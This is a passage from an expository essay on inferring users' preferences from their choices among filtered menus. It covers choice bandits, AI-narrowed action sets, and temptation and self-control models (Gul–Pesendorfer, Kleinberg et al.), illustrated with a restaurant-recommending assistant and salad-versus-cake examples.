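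Two 2026 papers relax other assumptions. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* lets an option's position on the menu affect its chance of being picked. Its algorithm's regret also grows roughly with √(N · T), an improvement on the bound for a 2025 algorithm, even when the learner doesn't know the position effects beforehand. *Poisson-MNL Bandit* lets the number of customers who arrive depend on the menu and its prices. This matters for experiments because people who get poor menus may stop coming.

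*Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification* (2026), by Lee and Oh, presents a method for choosing trial menus to identify the best menu with a set level of confidence. It assumes that options' appeal depends on shared features, which suits an assistant with thousands of restaurants better than learning a separate weight for each one.

### Narrowing choices to improve decisions

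An operator can also vary how many options it removes. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* to help people perform better in a game that requires a series of decisions.

At each step, an AI agent scores every possible action, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. It then draws one random boost, usually close to zero and never negative, and adds it to every score except the best. The person can choose the top action or any action whose boosted score is within ε of the top score, so she can choose anything when ε is 1 and usually only the top action when ε is 0.

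Suppose four actions score 1, 0.95, 0.89 and 0, and ε is 0.1. The second action always qualifies. The third needs a boost of at least 0.01, which it gets 32% of the time with the amount of noise the researchers used. The person sees the top three actions in those cases and only the top two the other 68% of the time.

The noise helps the search for the best ε by making the probability of each menu, and so the person's average result, change gradually with ε. Without it, a tiny change in ε could suddenly add an action to the menu. Because the results change gradually, the search algorithm can learn about a range of values by testing one. It first splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play several games at the midpoint of each half. It then discards any interval whose average result is too far below the best, splits the remaining intervals in half, and repeats with more games per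 interval.

The researchers recruited 1,600 people to play ten games each. A game takes place on a ten-by-ten grid of forest with a spreading fire. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the system fades the tiles it doesn't let them select. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left. The AI agent had trained on 150,000 simulated games and did much better than people playing alone.

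With the best degree of narrowing, people's average reward was 29.65% higher than unaided players' and 2.31% higher than the AI's. Both differences were statistically significant for values of ε between 0.08 and 0.12. The 2.31% gain may be somewhat overstated, because Straitouri and colleagues appear to have picked the best ε from the same games they used to measure its advantage. They also tested the search algorithm on the recorded games, where it found a good ε in fewer trials than an evenly spaced search. Their theoretical guarantee doesn't cover that test, because its bound on the probability of failure exceeds 1 at the setting they used.

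The researchers gave the players and the AI the same goal, to save as much forest as possible, so nobody had to infer what the players wanted. An assistant that helps someone choose dinner has no such score to optimise and can't use this search until it has another way to measure how well the dinner went.

The system's menus would also provide poor evidence about preferences. Every action except the top one gets the same boost, so their order never changes. With four actions, the only possible menus are the top one, the top two, the top three and all four. A person who likes the AI's top action best will pick it every time, so a learner can never infer how she ranks the others.

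Nested menus can be informative in other settings. Ahmadnejadsaein and colleagues recommend trial menus that each add the next most profitable products to the one before. Under the logit model, enough of these trial menus can identify a menu that earns close to the maximum, but only because customers can choose to buy nothing. An operator that wanted to learn preferences from a system like Straitouri and colleagues' could add a "none of these" option and sometimes leave out the top action at random.

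### When a worse list is worth showing

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how likely the filter is to be wrong and how long people will benefit from the correction. Take the filter that kept showing B and C, whose weights are 2 and 1, and left out A. If booking nothing has weight 1, the diner books from that list 75% of the time. Replacing C with A would raise that rate to 86% if A's weight is 4, but lower it to 71% if A's weight is 0.5.

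Suppose the operator tries {A, B} for 20 visits, which is enough to tell fairly reliably whether A is good or bad, and then keeps the better list for another 100. If A is bad, the trial loses 0.7 bookings. If A is good, the trial gains about 13 bookings over the 120 visits. The trial is worth running if there is more than about a 5% chance that A is good. If the diner will make only five more visits after the trial, that chance has to exceed 21%.

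This favours testing a few plausible options on people who use the assistant often. Testing 1,000 restaurants over twenty visits each would take 20,000 visits, so the operator would have to spread the trials over many diners. Some would get worse lists mainly for other people's benefit, though filling only the fifth place on each list at random keeps that burden small for each diner.

Counting bookings also misses some of the harm an experiment can do. If the assistant lists a bad restaurant as an experiment and the diner books it, the booking counts as a success. The operator would need to ask her how the meal was and count a poor one against the experiment.

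## What filtered choices reveal about conflicting desires

The methods described so far assume that the diner has a single ranking of the options, even if she overlooks some of them or defers to the assistant. But she may want cake whenever she sees it on a list and want an assistant that leaves it off. No single ranking of salad and cake describes both desires.

A log of a user's choices may show only one of her conflicting desires. If the assistant hides cake, she orders salad, and the log contains no sign that she would have ordered cake. If the assistant lists both and she orders cake, a filter trained on her choices will move cake up the list and may eventually drop the salad, after which the log will contain only cake. In both cases the learner predicts her orders correctly, so the operator has no reason to look for the other desire.

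Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the analogy of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad is probably safe, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by how much the guest ate.

### Choosing between menus

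The diner's choices between menus are a second source of evidence. In the morning, she might book a table at a restaurant that serves no desserts. If she had one fixed ranking and considered every dish, she would judge a menu only by its best dish, so adding cake could never make it worse.

The economist David Kreps studied choices between menus in 1979 to explain why people want more options. Suppose the diner doesn't know in the morning whether she will want ramen or pizza that evening, and each is equally likely. A meal is worth 3 to her if it is the one she wants and 1 if it isn't. A restaurant that serves only ramen or only pizza is worth 2 on average, while a food hall that serves both is worth 3. So she prefers the food hall, even though she will eat only one meal there.

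Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, use the same approach to explain why people want fewer options. In their example, a person prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but knows that she will crave a hamburger at lunchtime, so she picks a vegetarian restaurant. Each option x has two values. Its commitment value u(x) is what it would be worth if it were the only option, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

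U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

She picks the option with the highest u + v. If another option is more tempting, resisting it makes her worse off by the difference between the two v values. Suppose salad has u = 3 and v = 0, and cake has u = 1 and v = 4, or v = 1.5 on a day when she craves it less.

| Menu | She picks | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 3 |
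| Cake only | Cake | 1 |
| Both, when cake's v is 4 | Cake | (1 + 4) − 4 = 1 |
| Both, when cake's v is 1.5 | Salad | (3 + 0) − 1.5 = 1.5 |

When cake's v is 4, she gives in, and having salad on the menu doesn't help her. When cake's v is 1.5, she orders salad whether or not the assistant hides the cake. Hiding it still doubles the value of the menu, from 1.5 to 3, because she no longer has to resist the cake. An operator that compared her orders with and without the filter would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the filter was useless. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that whenever a person resists temptation in this way, she would prefer some smaller menu from which she would make the same choice.

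Her picks from menus depend only on u + v, so they can't separate the two desires, but her choices between menus can, especially if they include lotteries. On the day when cake's v is 1.5, she would be indifferent between the menu with both and a lottery that gave her the salad-only menu a quarter of the time and the cake-only menu otherwise, since 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. If the analyst sets the salad-only menu at 3 and the cake-only menu at 1, the menu with both is worth 1.5, so having to resist the cake lowers the menu's value by 1.5. Outside some extreme cases, a complete record of such choices determines both u and v, apart from the units and zero points. No assistant will have a complete record, but even one choice between a list with desserts and a list without them provides information that her orders don't, however many there are.

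The formula relies on a condition called set betweenness. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the combined menu can't be better than A or worse than B. The food hall violates this because it is better than either restaurant alone. Temptations that add up can violate it too. If she orders the salad anyway, the formula implies that hiding the cake doesn't help while an equally tempting ice cream stays on the menu. But a real diner may find two desserts harder to resist than one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases and leave them out to keep the model close to the standard one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini later challenged the condition in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009).

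### When more use means less benefit

Platforms mostly see what people do with the menus they are given. Kleinberg and colleagues ask what a platform could learn from this if its only aim were to make its users happy. In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control of a user who watches a stream of items. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. System 1 wants the next item with probability p, and when it does, the user keeps watching even if system 2 wants to stop. They call p the content's moreishness.

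While system 2 wants more, each item is worth v̄ on average. Afterwards, items are worth nothing. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she uses the platform at all,

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The table gives some results for v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
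|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the platform starts with the content in the first row and tries a change that lengthens sessions from 2 items to 3. The user's benefit rises from 4 to 6 if the new content holds system 2's interest for longer, but falls to 3 if it is only more moreish, and the session length is the same in both cases. If the platform kept making its content more moreish, sessions would lengthen until p reached 0.8, where the user gets no benefit. Beyond that point she would foresee that a visit wasn't worthwhile and stop coming.

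Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content, or it holds her interest for longer but gives her less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

The model also extends to menus. The user scans the options in random order and takes the first one that tempts system 1. System 2 chooses only if nothing does. If each option has a 10% chance of tempting her, a list of five includes at least one temptation 41% of the time, and a list of ten 65% of the time. A longer list gives system 2 better options but makes it less likely to get to choose. The list that maximises engagement therefore tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user. There are exceptions, because a user who fears getting drawn in may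 become choosier about whether to stay.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways a platform might tell these cases apart. It could survey users after sessions of different lengths, or ask how long they had wanted to stay. It could check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit. It could also suggest breaks during a session, since a user whose system 2 wants more will carry on afterward, while a user kept there only by system 1 may leave. Kleinberg and colleagues don't test any of these methods on real users.

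#### Later tests

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) combines choices with ratings. It assumes that both depend on an item's lasting value and its temptation, but that people give more weight to lasting value when rating an item than when choosing it. Suppose the diner gives lasting value a weight of 1/4 when choosing and 3/4 when rating, and salad and cake have their original u and v values.

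| | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.75 | 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 0 = 2.25 |
| Cake | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 4 = 3.25 | 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 4 = 1.75 |

A person chooses the cake but rates the salad higher. A learner that knew the weights and both scores could solve for u and v. Anwar and colleagues' method must also estimate the weights, which requires further assumptions, including some about what people would do if they left the platform.

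In simulations with 1,000 users, recommendations based on this method gave users more lasting value than recommendations based on clicks or ratings alone. The method also did best in a test that used real film ratings from MovieLens. However, the ratings came with no record of which films people were choosing from, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings, and they compared the recommenders on simulated users built from their own model's estimates. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but that assumption is the one most in doubt.

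There is better evidence from Twitter that what users click on differs from what they want. Anwar and colleagues cite a study by Milli and others in which users were more satisfied with political tweets selected by their stated preferences than with those selected by engagement. The result supports the general worry, but not any particular formula for separating the two desires.

Hiding a temptation doesn't guarantee that people will choose what is left. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one author rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. In the salad example, the salad-only menu is worth 3 because the diner can't get cake. If an assistant lists only salad but there is a bakery next door, she may get cake anyway, and the operator will see only that she booked nothing.

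Adding better options may not be enough either. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that optimising for engagement can leave users much worse off. It suggests listing popular items alongside risky ones that could turn out to be very good, which can help people discover things they like without reducing engagement much. This wouldn't help the diner on a day when cake's v is 4, because she orders the cake even with salad beside it.

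### Which choices should count

Whether hiding the cake makes the diner better off depends partly on which of her preferences the analyst counts. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. In older models, which go back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, the morning self and the lunchtime self have different preferences. Removing an option can never be a clear improvement in these models, because the lunchtime self loses something. Gul and Pesendorfer avoid this problem by giving the person one unchanging preference that covers menus as well as meals, so she is plainly better off without a temptation she didn't want.

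Bernheim and Rangel tried to judge welfare from choices without any model of how people make them. Under their criterion, y is better than x if a person sometimes picks y when x is available and never picks x when y is available. The criterion ranks cake above salad if the analyst counts only the diner's orders on days when cake's v is 4. If the analyst also counts that she chose a salad-only restaurant over a cake-only one in the morning, she has chosen each food over the other, and the criterion ranks neither above the other. That is suitably cautious, but it doesn't help an assistant decide what to list.

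Masatlioglu and colleagues object that the criterion can misjudge preferences even for someone with a single, stable ranking. Their example is a supermarket customer who prefers x to y but never sees it in the first aisle while y is in stock. The criterion ranks y above x for this customer.

Bernheim and Rangel have a partial reply, which Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Bernheim and Rangel wrote in 2007 that if an analyst knows a person is mistaken about which set she is choosing from, the analyst should take this into account. An analyst who knew which aisle the customer had visited would then not count her purchase of y as a choice over x. The reply works, but it weakens the criterion's appeal, which was that it seemed to need only choices. It now also needs evidence about what people thought was on offer. A log of shown menus supplies some of that evidence, but an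 analyst without one would have to assume something like an attention filter instead.

Neither side of this dispute can settle the cake case. The diner saw both options and always picked the one with the higher u + v, so her orders are consistent.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, argue that economists who want to discuss well-being must make assumptions about what is in people's minds. They distinguish behavioural preferences, which describe a person's choices, from mental preferences, which reflect her well-being. Their most extreme example is someone who, because of a mistake or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that will make him least happy. His choices pass every test of consistency, but the ranking they reveal is the reverse of his mental preferences.

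Rubinstein and Salant argue that an analyst can still learn from such choices by stating how the person chooses and working out what the choices imply under that procedure. In one example, a traveller first rules out any hotel that costs more and has fewer stars than another on the list, then picks the best of the rest. Suppose the same procedure explains the diner who chose the ramen bar from a list of three but the bistro once the pizzeria had gone. Then the pizzeria had ruled out the bistro, and she ranks the bistro above the ramen bar when neither is ruled out. Rubinstein and Salant add that analysts should use whatever else they can observe, such as the order of a list.

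This position seems the most useful for an assistant's operator, which has to decide whether to act on the diner's orders or on her request to hide cake. The operator can't decide this from her orders alone. It needs a reason to trust one kind of choice more than the other, and should be able to state it.

### What a request to filter proves

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the diner knows what is on each menu she chooses between. Someone who tells an assistant to leave out desserts usually can't see the full menu or what the filter removes, so she is choosing between the filtered and unfiltered menus as she imagines them.

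Suppose the city also has grain bowls, with u = 8 and v = 0, but only at cafés that also serve cake, which has v = 4. If the assistant lists everything, she will order a grain bowl and resist the cake, so the menu is worth 8 − 4 = 4. She asks for the filter because she expects it to remove the cake and leave the bowls, which would make the menu worth 8. But the filter removes every café that serves cake, leaving only salad, worth 3. Her request made sense given what she believed, but it left her worse off, and she may never find out. A learner would be wrong to conclude from her request that she prefers the filtered list to the full one.

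A diner who asks an assistant to hide cake from menus, knowing exactly what the filter does, may find cake hard to resist, may never eat dessert and want a shorter list, or may be booking for a friend with diabetes. Only the first reason involves conflicting desires. Temptation becomes the likelier explanation if she often orders cake when she comes across it elsewhere, and then asks the assistant to keep hiding it. Patterns across many users can also help reveal such conflicts. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more people voluntarily add break reminders to their feeds as a platform optimises for engagement, the platform can infer that it is raising engagement while making them worse off.

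The timing of a request matters too. A request in the morning about that evening's list is close to the commitment that Gul and Pesendorfer describe. A setting that the diner can switch off at the table is a much weaker commitment, because she can still order the cake with one tap. If she switches it off at eight in the evening, she may have given in to temptation, or she may have noticed that the grain bowls were missing. When she sets up the filter, an operator could offer her the option of a delay before any change takes effect. If she still wants the filter off the next morning, she probably has a reason other than a craving.

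The operator can also make the request better evidence by telling her what the filter would remove before she decides. A message that the filter will drop 140 places, 60 of them cafés that also serve lunch, would let her correct the mistake about the grain bowls without showing her any cake. Asking about particular removed options is otherwise a good way to learn about them, but it could defeat the purpose here, because asking her at dinnertime whether she would have preferred the chocolate cake presents the option she asked not to see.

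If she doesn't ask the assistant to hide desserts, we can conclude even less. She may not know that it can, or may not foresee that she will be tempted, whereas the people in both models correctly predict their own behaviour. She may also want cake on the list for the occasional birthday, as Kreps's account of flexibility would suggest, and put up with the temptation on other evenings.

A user who can't ask for a filter may try to make the same request through her clicks. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a user who wants calm music while she works. She chooses the first song, but autoplay continues until she stops it, and the algorithm favours whatever keeps her listening longest. Suppose lively music keeps her listening for 20 songs and calm music for 5, and she always accepts calm music. She then has to turn down lively music more than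 three quarters of the time before offering calm music gets the algorithm more listening on average. A learner that treated those refusals as ordinary choices would infer that she disliked lively music, when she may only have wanted the service to stop offering it during working hours.
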